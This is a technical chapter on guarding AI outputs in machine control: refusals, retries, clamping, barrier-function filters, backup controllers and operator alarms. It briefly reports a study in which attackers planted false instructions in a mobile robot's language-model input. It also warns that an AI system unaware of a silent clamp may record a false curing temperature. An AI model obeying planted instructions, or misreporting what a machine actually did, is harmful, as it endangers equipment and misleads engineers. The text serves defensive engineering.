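An AI system that receives only the word "error" has to guess what to change. A useful refusal includes the value that failed, the limit it broke and the machine's current state, plus the line number if the output is a program. The message also needs fresh sensor readings because, as the experiment with the heaters shows, the AI system will otherwise base its next proposal on conditions that have changed.

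Even a clear reason does not guarantee a better second attempt. Vyas and Mercangöz gave language models diagrams of a system's possible states and the permitted moves between them, and asked for a route from a fault back to normal operation. Software followed each proposed route and reported any move that was not permitted, and the model then had up to five more attempts. On 20 diagrams with 25 states each, OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route for 16 at the first attempt and for all 20 within the retry limit. A small Llama model from Meta found valid routes for 5 at the first attempt and only 6 after the retries. The models were told to avoid routes that had already failed, but most of the new attempts repeated one.

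Retries are useful when the model is nearly right, and otherwise mostly waste time. Software can end the attempts early if it detects an exact repeat. It should also count attempts per task, not per proposal, because otherwise a change from 235 °C to 234.9 °C would restart the count. Live control also needs a time limit, since five attempts might take longer than is safe.

The most important part of a retry limit is what happens when the attempts run out. In the design that Vyas and Mercangöz describe, control then passes to a conservative fallback or a human operator. In their experiments, however, the software selected the last route in the planning task and applied the best command available in the heater task. A command could therefore reach the heaters even though it had failed a check. The order of the checks made this worse. The software first tested whether a command would bring the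 temperature closer to its target, and checked that the power was within bounds only if the command passed. A command that failed the first test might therefore have reached the heaters without a power check.

That may be acceptable for a pair of laboratory heaters with a maximum power of 0.3 watts. On a production machine, it would mean that the refusal only delayed the output. The researchers had also tested a conventional temperature controller on the same equipment, which could have served as a fallback. Its average error was 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for the language model, so switching to it would probably have improved accuracy as well.

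Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, built a stricter version for a mobile robot that has to find an object in a room. Before each forward move, ordinary code checks the distance to obstacles in a range of directions around the robot's heading:

*measured distance − length of the move ≥ safety distance*

If the nearest obstacle is 1,000 mm away and the safety distance is 300 mm, the code allows a move of 700 mm and refuses one of 800 mm. After a refusal, the language model gets up to three more attempts, with information about the earlier failures. If they all fail, the software marks the mission as failed and executes none of them. The researchers found that more attempts brought only marginal gains and used more computing.

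The experiment tested the robot while attackers planted false instructions in its input. A completed mission scored 1, and an unfinished one earned partial credit. On a real robot, the defences raised the score from 0.36 to 0.50 under obvious attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under subtler ones. The defences also included a warning in the model's instructions and a memory of earlier steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much the refusals and retries contributed. A robot in a room also has an easy safe state, since it can stand still.

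*Rollback*, a third way to recover, returns the machine to an earlier configuration that worked. It is useful when the AI system changes how a controller behaves and not just a single setpoint. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies AI to machines that print or coat a long sheet of material as it passes over rollers. The sheet wrinkles or tears if its tension is wrong. A language model proposes new settings for the tension controller, and software tests them in simulation.

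The new settings must pass three tests. The motor commands must stay within limits on their size and rate of change, performance must be better than under the current settings, and the tension must stay close enough to its target even if the simulation's assumptions are somewhat wrong. If a proposal fails any of these tests, the current settings stay in use and the language model revises its proposal. This gives much of the benefit of a rollback, because the machine never leaves a working configuration.

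A real rollback is for settings that pass the tests and then perform badly on the machine. Li and colleagues list "automatic rollback preparation" as a capability of their system but report no results for it. Their tests do show why it might be needed. After their first controller performed well in simulation, they deployed it on a second simulation that stood in for the real machine and had different properties, such as 50% more friction in the motors. There, the tension in several parts of the sheet was off by more than 3 newtons. Two rounds of changes cut the typical error by 56% in a test with a change in tension, and three rounds cut it by 82% in a test with a change in speed. They left tests on physical equipment for future work.

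| Design | After a refusal | When attempts run out | Measured result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater control (Vyas and Mercangöz) | New attempt, while the old command keeps running | Fallback or operator in the design; best available command in the experiment | Average error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for a conventional controller | Real laboratory heaters |
| Mobile robot (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to three new attempts | Mission fails | Score under attack rose from 0.36 to 0.50 and from 0.25 to 0.32 | Real robot, with further tests in simulation |
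| Roll-to-roll line (Li and colleagues) | Revised proposal, while the current settings stay in use | Last approved settings stay in use | Tension error fell by 56% and 82% | Simulation only |

Rollback restores the previous settings, which protects the next part but can't repair a sheet that a bad setting has already torn or paint it has overcured. Rollback also needs a trigger, such as a tension error above a set value for 2 seconds, and a record of which configuration last worked with the material now on the machine.

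### Offering only permitted actions

A designer can avoid many refusals by letting the AI system choose only from a list of actions. *MillBill* does this with cutting tools, and *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) does it with 3D printer settings.

In this system, ordinary software checks a set of print settings and reports likely problems, such as weak bonding between layers. A language model chooses the most important problem and picks up to two changes from a list. Each change raises or lowers one setting, or switches an option such as the pattern inside the part. An optimisation program uses these choices to search for better values, and the cycle repeats 40 times. The language model influences the search but does not write the final settings.

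Samani and Atkeson compared ways of choosing printer settings for 100 parts. Their system found the best settings for 78 of them, and the evaluation software flagged none of its choices as likely to fail. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for complete settings directly, the software flagged 15% of each chatbot's answers. It flagged 6% of the parts with the printer's default settings, or 9% after a simple program had turned each part to a better position.

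However, the list does not explain the 0% rate of flagged settings. The same optimisation program without a language model also had no flagged settings, although it found the best settings for only 7 parts. Both versions could test many candidates and discard those that the evaluation software rejected, whereas the chatbots had one attempt and no feedback. That software also scored the results, which favours the methods that used it to search. The researchers printed only a few parts and compared them by eye. Their study is good evidence for letting a language model suggest changes when software checks the candidates, but weaker evidence that a restricted list makes the result safe.

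A list of permitted actions also leaves two gaps. First, if an action includes a number, that number needs a limit. The mobile robot could only move, turn or stop, but it could still hit a wall if it moved too far. Second, two permitted actions can be harmful together, such as raising the oven temperature and lengthening the curing time. Software has to check the combined effect as well as whether each action is on the list.

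The list of permitted actions can also be too short. Samani and Atkeson acknowledge that theirs leaves out some useful changes. If no action on the list suits the situation, the AI system must choose a poor one unless the list includes "change nothing" and "ask a person".

### What refusals cost

Refusing an output can stop production. Suppose an AI system prepares a milling program at 2 a.m. and the software correctly refuses it. If the retries fail and nobody arrives until 6 a.m., the machine stands idle for four hours. A queue of programs that have already run successfully would reduce the loss, because the machine could run one of them while the refused program waits for an engineer, but only if the right material and tools were already loaded.

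Repeated requests take time and computing power. In simulation, the defences that Zhang and colleagues added increased the robot's response time under attack from about 5.6 seconds to between 6.6 and 7.1 seconds. On the real robot, the increase was less than a tenth of a second. Such delays matter mainly in live control.

Nuisance stops can cost more than either, because they interrupt safe work. How often they happen depends on the software's error rate and how many outputs it checks. If it wrongly refuses one safe output in a thousand, a machine that receives 20 programs a day will have a nuisance stop about every 50 days. At the same error rate, an AI system that sends a new setpoint every 5 seconds, or 17,280 a day, will have about 17 wrongful refusals a day. People may not notice if each refusal only keeps the previous setpoint for 5 seconds. But if each one shuts down the line for 20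 minutes, the line loses almost six hours a day, and people will look for a way to switch the limit off.

The designer can therefore make a single refusal less disruptive without loosening the limit. The oven might keep its last setpoint after one refusal, switch to a fixed, proven recipe after three in a row, and shut down only if the measured temperature also leaves its safe range. The software should log every refused output with its reason, so that engineers can identify mistaken refusals. If most refusals involve one parameter, the likely causes are a limit that is too strict, a faulty sensor or an AI system that is using the wrong data. Only the first is a reason to change the limit.

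## Changing an output to fit the limits

A refusal leaves the machine without a new value. A *safety filter* avoids this by changing the unsafe output into a permitted one and sending that to the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the *desired* input, which the AI system or a person requests, from the *actual* input, which reaches the machine. The filter has to keep the machine safe and the actual input as close to the desired one as safety allows.

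Most of the trouble with filters comes from deciding what counts as "close" to the requested output. An oven setpoint one degree off will usually do the same job, but a cut one millimetre off may ruin the part.

### Clamping and rate limiting

Clamping is the simplest kind of filter. If an oven's permitted setpoints run from 150 to 230 °C, the rule is:

actual = min(230, max(150, desired))

A hard clamp with an upper limit of 230 °C changes a request for 235 °C to 230 °C and leaves a request for 210 °C unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, which level off gradually towards the limit, such as the function tanh for a range of −1 to 1. Smooth clamps suit some mathematical methods that need a curve without corners, but they also alter requests already within the limits. For example, tanh changes a permitted request for 0.9 to about 0.72. A hard clamp is better where people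 expect the oven to match what the screen shows.

A rate limiter clamps the change instead of the value:

actual = previous + min(r × Δt, max(−r × Δt, desired − previous))

Here r is the permitted rate and Δt is the time since the last command. At 2 °C per minute, with a command every 5 seconds, the setpoint can move by about 0.17 °C per command. If a bad reading makes the AI system output 220 °C once and then return to 205 °C, the oven's temperature hardly changes. If the system keeps outputting 220 °C, the setpoint eventually reaches it, so a rate limiter only delays the effect of a lasting error.

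A filter that limits how much a setting can change at each step has to compare each request with the last value the filter applied. If it compares each request with the previous request instead, an AI system can request 220 °C twice, and the second request will pass in full because it is the same as the first.

### Projection onto a permitted combination

Clamps limit each number separately, so they don't enforce limits on combinations. Suppose two heaters can each draw up to 8 kW but share a 10 kW supply. A request for 8 and 6 kW is within both individual limits but overloads the supply by 4 kW.

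*Projection* replaces the request with the nearest combination that satisfies every limit. For the heaters, software looks for the powers a and b that minimise

(a − 8)² + (b − 6)²

while a and b are each between 0 and 8 and add up to no more than 10. The answer takes 2 kW from each heater, which leaves 6 and 4 kW. A simpler alternative is to scale both requests by 10/14, which gives 5.7 and 4.3 kW.

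Scaling and projection both give safe outputs that are almost equally far from the request, but only scaling keeps the ratio between the two heaters. That ratio matters if the heaters warm two ends of an oven and the AI system chose 4 to 3 to keep the temperature even. Projection would change it to 3 to 2. If the heaters serve separate machines, the ratio doesn't matter and neither method has an obvious advantage.

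Projection also depends on the units. Suppose paint overcooks if the temperature in °C plus twice the curing time in minutes exceeds 248. A request for 218 °C and 20 minutes gives 258, which is 10 over the limit. If the software measures distance in degrees and minutes, the nearest permitted combination is 216 °C for 16 minutes. If it measures time in seconds, a change of one minute counts as 60, so the software barely changes the time and returns about 208 °C for 20 minutes. So engineers should choose how much weight each parameter gets, for example by dividing each one by the width of its normal range.

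In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that small rounding errors sometimes left the projection software with no solution, so a filter that uses projection needs a fallback action to send when the calculation fails. They also noticed that projection puts the machine at the edge of what is permitted. After a few unsafe requests in a row, very few safe actions remained.

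### Slowing down before the limit

Some AI systems control a heater's power directly, so a limit on the setpoint does not restrain them. An oven at 229 °C that is heating at 0.5 °C per second and takes 6 seconds to respond will pass a 230 °C limit whatever the AI system does next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

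A *control barrier function* deals with this by tying the permitted speed of approach to the distance left. Let T be the measured temperature and h = 230 − T the distance to the ceiling, with 230 °C taken from the earlier calculation of margins. In the form given by Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, the condition is:

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that the engineer chooses, and the simplest choice multiplies h by a constant. With a constant of 0.1 per second, the condition becomes:

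permitted heating rate = 0.1 × (230 − T) °C per second

The permitted heating rate is 1 °C per second at 220 °C, 0.2 °C per second at 228 °C, and zero at 230 °C. This oven cannot heat faster than 0.5 °C per second, so the filter has no effect below 225 °C. If the AI system keeps commanding full power, the 5 °C gap between 225 °C and 230 °C shrinks to about 1.8 °C after 10 seconds and 0.7 °C after 20, but in theory never reaches zero.

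The filter then converts the permitted heating rate into a power command. Suppose the oven needs 3 kW to hold its temperature, and each extra kilowatt heats it by 0.1 °C per second. At 228 °C the AI system outputs a command for 8 kW, which would heat the oven at 0.5 °C per second. The filter sends 5 kW instead, the closest power that stays within the permitted 0.2 °C per second.

A larger constant lets the machine work closer to its limit. At 0.5 per second, the filter would not act until 229 °C, leaving very little time to respond if something went wrong. The machine must also be physically able to follow the rule. Suppose an axis may approach a wall at no more than 10 times its remaining distance per second. At 100 mm/s, following this rule means braking at 1,000 mm/s². If the motor can manage only 500 mm/s², the axis will break the rule even though the filter's arithmetic is correct. Halving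 the constant to 5 would reduce the braking needed at that speed to what the motor can manage. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that such bounds on control complicate the design of barrier functions in general.

### Switching to a backup controller

The methods so far adjust a request, but in the *Simplex architecture* the filter discards it and hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. The AI system can have any level of complexity, because safety depends on the backup controller and the rule for switching to it.

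Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from 2016 in which a similar arrangement saved a student pilot. He passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic voice warning and three radio calls from his instructor got no response in time. A ground-collision system then took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not have to identify why the pilot was flying at the ground, just as an oven's backup does not have to identify why an AI system set the heat too high.

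The switch to the backup has to happen while the backup can still succeed. In the example oven, a backup that turns off the heater at a reading of 230 °C leaves exactly the margin calculated earlier, but turning it off at 235 °C would be too late.

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, avoid a fixed threshold by checking for an escape route before each command:

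1. The filter predicts where the machine would be after the requested command.
2. It generates many possible sequences of later commands and simulates each one from there.
3. If at least one sequence stays safe, the filter passes the request and stores that sequence as the new backup.
4. If none does, it ignores the request and runs the next command of the backup it stored earlier.

The machine therefore always has a safe fallback that the filter has already found. The prediction must extend far enough ahead to include a complete stop. An axis that travels at 100 mm per second and brakes at 500 mm/s² needs 0.2 seconds to stop, so a filter that predicts only 0.1 seconds ahead would detect some collisions too late to avoid them. The filter may also override a harmless request because none of the sequences it tried was safe. Park and colleagues bound the probability that it overlooks a safe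 one.

If the AI system keeps driving the process towards the limit, control can flip rapidly between it and the backup, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues call chatter. On the oven, this could wear out the heater's relay. One remedy is to switch to the backup at 230 °C but return control to the AI system only once the temperature has fallen to 220 °C. Barrier functions avoid most of the problem because they correct the command gradually. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most existing filters still intervene either fully or not at all, and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this part of the design.

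### When a permitted output does the wrong job

A filter can satisfy every limit and still spoil the work, because the limits do not describe what the output was for.

The problems with clamping are clearest in toolpaths. On the sand-drawing machine with Marlin's firmware, clamping cut off the end of the pattern. It affects diagonal moves more, because clamping one axis changes the direction of the whole line. For example, a program might request a straight cut from (0, 0) to (700, 350) on a machine whose X axis ends at 650 mm. If the controller clamps only X, the tool goes to (650, 350). Halfway along, it is already about 11 mm from the intended line, even though every position requested in that area was within the limits. In relative coordinates, each later move could also start 50 mm from where the program expects. Stopping at (650, 325) would keep the tool on the line, but the part would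 still be incomplete. For toolpaths, it is usually better to refuse the program.

Clamping can also break the link between two parameters. Suppose that an AI system asks for a spindle speed of 18,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and a feed rate of 3,000 mm per minute, using a cutter with two cutting edges, or flutes. The spindle can only reach 12,000 rpm. What matters to the cutter is how much material each edge removes as it passes:

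cut per tooth = feed rate ÷ (spindle speed × number of flutes)

| | Spindle speed | Feed rate | Cut per tooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 18,000 rpm | 3,000 mm/min | 0.083 mm |
| Clamp the speed alone | 12,000 rpm | 3,000 mm/min | 0.125 mm |
| Clamp the speed and scale the feed | 12,000 rpm | 2,000 mm/min | 0.083 mm |

A filter can make a machine less safe by lowering the spindle speed without lowering the feed rate. If it cuts the speed to two-thirds of what the AI system planned, each edge takes a cut 50% thicker than planned, which can snap a thin cutter. Grbl would do this because it caps spindle speed and feed rate separately. Reducing the feed rate to two-thirds as well keeps each cut at the planned thickness, though the job takes longer. The filter can do this only if someone has configured it to adjust the two settings together.

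*Integrator windup* is slower to appear. Many controllers correct a persistent error by adding it up over time. Suppose a program raises its requested oven setpoint by 1 °C for every minute that the parts are too cold, and lowers it by 1 °C for every minute that they are too hot. A clamp holds the actual setpoint at 230 °C. If the parts are still too cold when the request reaches that limit, the request keeps rising, and after 20 more minutes it is 250 °C. When the parts become too hot, the program needs another 20 minutes to bring the request back down to 230 °C, and the oven stays at its maximum setpoint all that time.

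The usual fix is to stop adding to the sum while the clamp is active, or to restart it from the value the filter actually applied. Conventional controllers often have this built in. An AI system that bases each request on its previous one can have the same fault, and its developers may not know to look for it.

Clamping can also make a gross error look plausible. If someone entering a target for the AI system types 2,050 instead of 205.0 and the system passes the number on, the clamp turns it into 230 °C. That looks like an ordinary setting, and the parts cure 25 °C hotter than intended. A refusal would have exposed the typing error at once. A request for 231 °C is probably a sensible one that went slightly too far, but a request for 2,050 °C shows that something upstream is broken. The software should therefore limit the size of the correction, perhaps to 2 °C for this oven, and refuse any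 output that needs a larger one.

### Records of commands that never ran

All these faults are harder to find when the filter changes an output silently. If the AI system requests 235 °C and receives no notice of the change, it may report that the batch cured at 235 °C. The report then goes into the quality records, and an engineer who investigates a soft coating two months later will start from the wrong temperature.

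The false record can become dangerous if somebody learns from it. Suppose the AI system outputs a setpoint of 245 °C for each of twenty batches, the clamp lowers each one to 230 °C, and all the parts come out well. The log of requests then contains twenty apparent successes at a temperature that degrades the material. A new model trained on that log will learn that 245 °C is fine. The clamp will hide the mistake until someone uses the model on an oven whose limit is wrong or missing.

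The filter should therefore record the desired value, the actual value and the limit that caused the change, and send the actual value back to the AI system. People also need to monitor how often the filter intervenes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a persistently active filter can take a system far from its intended behaviour, because the filter puts the constraints ahead of the task. A filter that changes half of all outputs is largely controlling the machine, even though it wasn't designed to make good parts.

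### Experiments with filters in reinforcement learning

The best evidence on how filters affect learning comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers sort the filters into three kinds. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or by a backup controller. *Projection* changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. *Masking* lets the AI system choose only among safe actions.

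Krasowski and colleagues compared all three filters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a small drone steady. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered systems still had some after training. Replacement had the highest average reward on the drone task and intervened least. The researchers advised against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

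The result is surprising because projection stays closer to the AI system's original output. One explanation is that random safe actions make the system explore more, whereas projection keeps returning it to the boundary. More exploration helps in a simulator, but on a production oven a random setpoint between 150 and 230 °C would be useless, even though it is safe. Replacing the output with a proven setting is more practical, and this method was also among the best performers.

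Masking did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the drone. The version tested for continuous values needs a safe range that is a box with the same centre as the full range. For the two heaters, each with a full range of 0 to 8 kW, the largest such box that respects the shared supply runs from 3 to 5 kW per heater. The method would rescale every request to fit that box, so a request to turn both heaters off would produce 3 kW from each. Masking is much easier for a short list of discrete actions.

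This comparison is several years old and covers two balancing tasks, so it is weak evidence about ovens or milling, but newer work has not replaced it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still relies on it for the claim that replacement performs best. Recent research has focused on why projection makes learning difficult and what to do about it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to *action aliasing*, in which different requests are changed to the same output. With the two heaters, requests for 8 and 6 kW, 7 and 5 kW, and 6 and 4 kW all end up as 6 and 4 kW, so they all earn the same reward. The AI system gets no signal that 7 and 5 kW was closer to the allowed output than 8 and 6 kW, and so has no incentive to improve its requests.

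A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

reward − w × (distance between desired and actual)²

With w = 0.1, the request for 8 and 6 kW loses 0.8 points and the request for 7 and 5 kW loses 0.2, so the AI system can now learn that the second is better. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four simulated tasks. With A2C, one of their two learning algorithms, a penalty clearly improved the results for a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved them for an energy system that had to balance indoor temperature against electricity costs. It slightly worsened the results for steering around obstacles by the shortest route. The best route runs close to the obstacles, which makes a penalty harder to balance against performance. Many production processes also run best near a limit, so a bigger penalty may not be better.

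They also tried building the filter into the AI system, so that training could account for exactly how the filter changes each action. With TD3, their other algorithm, the basic version often did worse than an external filter, and several training runs never converged. Improved versions matched or beat an external filter with penalties but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so an external filter is the sensible place to start.

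A penalty for exceeding limits does not replace a filter. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both on a simulated cart that balances a pole. With neither, the system was outside its limits in 23.0% of time steps. A penalty alone reduced this to 21.8%, and the average reward fell from 88.5 to 54.4. A barrier filter reduced violations to zero, with an average reward of 88.6. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but the difference in safety is large.

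If a factory trains an AI system without a filter and adds one afterwards, the filter may still keep the machine safe, but performance is likely to suffer. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and an AI system together, rewards fell when the researchers stopped the AI system from learning through the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the AI system proposed more unsafe actions and so gave the filter worse data to learn from. A filter with fixed rules would not have this data problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also accounts for the filter during training. It adds a term that rewards the AI system for proposing actions close to what the filter would allow, so that the filter steps in less often and changes less when it does.

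The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the system that estimates an action's value should learn from the action that ran, not just the one proposed. Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped with projection but hurt with replacement, perhaps because the replacement was so unlike what the AI system would have chosen. Keeping the proposed action in the training record and adding a penalty worked best for both. A factory that logs both the proposed action and the one that ran can use either method.

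### What a filter's guarantee assumes

Papers on barrier functions and backup controllers often prove that the machine will stay safe whatever the AI system outputs. These proofs are about a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

An ordinary error in the barrier filter's assumptions can push the oven past its temperature ceiling. The filter's rule is based on the oven needing 3 kW to hold its temperature. If the oven is nearly empty and needs only 2 kW, every command from the filter heats it slightly more than expected. When the AI system keeps sending the filter commands for full power, the temperature settles at 231 °C, above the ceiling it was supposed never to reach. The rule also depends on the heater responding at once. With the correct power figures but a 6-second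 delay, the temperature would peak at about 230.6 °C.

Neither error would degrade the material, because the ceiling of 230 °C already includes margins. An engineer who trusted the proof and raised the ceiling to 239 °C would lose that protection. Park and colleagues' method also assumes that the filter can predict the machine's motion exactly. Krasowski and colleagues allow for disturbances, but only up to a size that someone has to specify in advance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* identifies prediction error as the main indicator of how well a filter works in the cart experiments and related tests. It is therefore worth measuring that error on the real machine during commissioning.

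The filter also needs accurate information about the machine's current state. If the temperature sensor comes loose and reads 180 °C when the oven is at 229 °C, the barrier rule permits heating at 5 °C per second, ten times what the oven can do, so the filter passes every request. As Or points out, a barrier function does not itself check whether the reading is valid. Or's suggestion is to approve an action only if it would be safe for every state consistent with the evidence. If a reading could be wrong by up to 3 °C, the filter should assume the oven is 3 °C hotter than the reading, unless the ceiling already allows for that error, as it does here. That margin does not cover a loose sensor, so the filter needs separate checks, such as whether the reading rises when the heater is on. If the AI system uses the same sensor, a fault will give both the AI system and the filter the wrong temperature.

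A filter that keeps a machine inside its safe region is guaranteed to work only if the machine starts there. If someone switches the filter on when the oven is already outside that region, at 236 °C, the barrier rule requires the oven to cool at 0.6 °C per second. It may not cool that fast even with the heater off.

Finally, the command has to take effect. If the heater's relay has welded shut, the oven will keep drawing 8 kW however many times the filter commands 3 kW. Only something that can disconnect the power by another route, such as the separate cut-out, will stop it.

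## Warning and letting the output through

A warning leaves the output unchanged. The oven heats to whatever temperature the AI system proposed, and harm is prevented only if a person notices the message, works out what is wrong and acts in time. The F-16 pilot who passed out also had a voice warning, and it made no difference. A factory operator may fail to act for more ordinary reasons, such as being at another machine or having dismissed 200 similar messages since the shift began.

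### What a warning needs

Refineries and chemical plants have formal rules for alarms, and most of these rules also apply to warnings about AI outputs. One of the main standards is ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which covers every alarm that a control system presents to an operator. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Engineers also use EEMUA 191, a guide published by the equipment users' association EEMUA. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

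Under ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, an alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator that something is abnormal and needs a timely response. According to *Alarm Management*, a guide by the consultancy exida, this definition excludes messages for maintenance technicians or managers, notices that a pump has stopped when it was supposed to, and limits that only record data when a value crosses them.

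Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

Suppose the AI system proposes 226 °C for an oven that normally runs at 205 to 220 °C. The message "output outside normal range" gives the operator no useful action to take. A better message would be "Oven 3: 226 °C proposed, normal maximum 220. Measure the part. If it is thinner than 8 mm, set 215 °C." It should go to the person running oven 3 on that shift, and to a named deputy if nobody acknowledges it within a couple of minutes. If the engineers writing a message cannot think of an action to include, they should send it to a log instead.

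### How much time the operator has

The time before a value reaches its limit is:

time = (limit − current value) ÷ rate of change

An oven that is 10 °C below its temperature limit and heating at 0.5 °C per second reaches the limit in 20 seconds. An axis moving at 30 metres per minute (500 mm per second) crosses 50 mm of clearance in 0.1 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a warning, let alone stop the axis.

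The operator doesn't get all of this time, because the machine needs some of it to respond. If the axis can brake at 5,000 mm/s², it needs 25 mm to stop, so the operator would have to press the button within 0.05 seconds. For the oven, a warning at 230 °C nominally leaves 20 seconds before the material degrades at 240 °C. Sensor error, overshoot and the switching delay can use up that whole 10 °C margin, so even an operator who reacts instantly may be too late.

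*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, assumes that an operator needs an average of ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. At full power, the example oven would heat by 300 °C in that time, so the warning would have to sound at −70 °C to give the operator ten minutes before the oven reached 230 °C.

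A slow fault is different. If a drifting sensor or a worn part makes the oven's temperature creep up by 0.5 °C per minute, the same 10 °C lasts 20 minutes. Engineers can then turn the formula round to find where the warning should sound:

warning threshold = limit − (rate of change × time the operator needs)

For the slow fault this gives 230 − (0.5 × 10), or 225 °C. The calculation has to use the rate for the fault that the warning is meant to catch. An oven with a drift warning at 225 °C still needs an automatic limit for a heater that is stuck on full power.

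### Warnings, confirmations and log entries

People use the word "warning" for several designs that behave differently when nobody is looking at the screen.

| Design | What happens if nobody responds | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before execution | The output runs anyway | Until the run starts |
| Required confirmation | The output waits | For a program, as long as the job can wait; in live control, as long as the previous setpoint is safe |
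| Warning during execution | The output keeps running | The time given by the formula above |
| Log entry | The output keeps running | None, since people read it later |

The best time for a warning that needs judgement is before a program starts. No part of the machine is moving towards a limit yet, so the operator has time to look at the drawing or call an engineer. The software can also show the warning and then delay the start, for example by ten minutes, but the program still runs if the operator is away for that time.

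A required confirmation reverses that default. It works like a refusal until someone answers, so it can leave a machine idle overnight. In live control, the proposal can also go out of date before the operator confirms it. Suppose the AI system proposes 226 °C at 2:00 because the parts are too cold, and the operator confirms at 2:20. By then the parts may be warm enough, and the extra heat would overcure them. The confirmation request should therefore expire after a short time, and the software should repeat all its checks when the operator confirms.

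When a warning appears during execution, the output has already had some effect, so "cancel" may not be a sensible option. Stopping a milling tool halfway through a cut can mark the part, for example, so the warning may need to include an instruction to pause at the end of the pass. The designer has to work out these actions beforehand, as with the safe state after a refusal.

A log entry doesn't protect the batch that triggered it, but it also doesn't distract the operator. If the AI system's proposals for the same part rise from 216 °C to 219 °C over a month, no single value justifies a warning. An engineer who checks the log once a week will still notice the rise, which could mean that a sensor is starting to read low.

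### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire. During the morning, staff shut down every unit in the affected part of the site except a cracking unit. About five hours after the trouble began, there was an explosion at that unit.

According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and could then escape only through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system could not cope with that much liquid. An outlet pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away.

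The operators faced a barrage of alarms for those five hours, and HSE concluded that the excessive number made their response less effective. HSE also identified poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would not have opened the valve, but the operators had hours to respond and still couldn't pick out the alarms that mattered.

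A false reading like the valve's can also leave an operator with 50 messages about the consequences and none about the cause.

### Counting the warnings before switching them on

A designer can estimate how many warnings an operator will get. Suppose one operator looks after 40 machines, and the AI system makes 400 changes on each machine in an eight-hour shift. If the software flags 5% of those 16,000 changes, the operator gets 800 warnings per shift, or about 17 every ten minutes.

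The IChemE Safety Centre guide, which draws its benchmarks from the ISA, IEC and EEMUA documents, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console. It rates about two in ten minutes as sub-optimal and anything higher as poor. More than ten in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*, which the operator cannot manage effectively. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood, but the operator with 40 machines would be in one for the whole shift.

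These benchmarks are for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. A machine operator who only has to glance at a part may not need ten minutes for each warning. But even at 20 seconds each, 800 warnings would take almost four and a half hours, and the operator has other work to do.

To meet the target of one alarm every ten minutes, the software could flag at most 48 changes per shift, or 0.3% of them. The machines' ordinary alarms also count toward that 48. Hiring more people is not a realistic alternative, because bringing the original load down to the target would take about 17 operators.

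Repeated warnings usually make up much of the load. If thick parts need 226 °C all day and the AI system sends 400 small changes around that value, one oven will produce 400 warnings about the same fact. The software should give one warning per batch and apply the operator's answer until the batch ends. Similarly, operators in process plants can *shelve* an alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

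A warning can also repeat because the output hovers around a threshold. If the normal range ends at 220 °C and the AI system alternates between 219.9 and 220.1 °C, the warning turns on and off every few seconds. Engineers call this a *chattering alarm*. One remedy is a *deadband*, a gap between the values at which the warning starts and stops. For example, the warning might appear above 220 °C and clear only below 218 °C.

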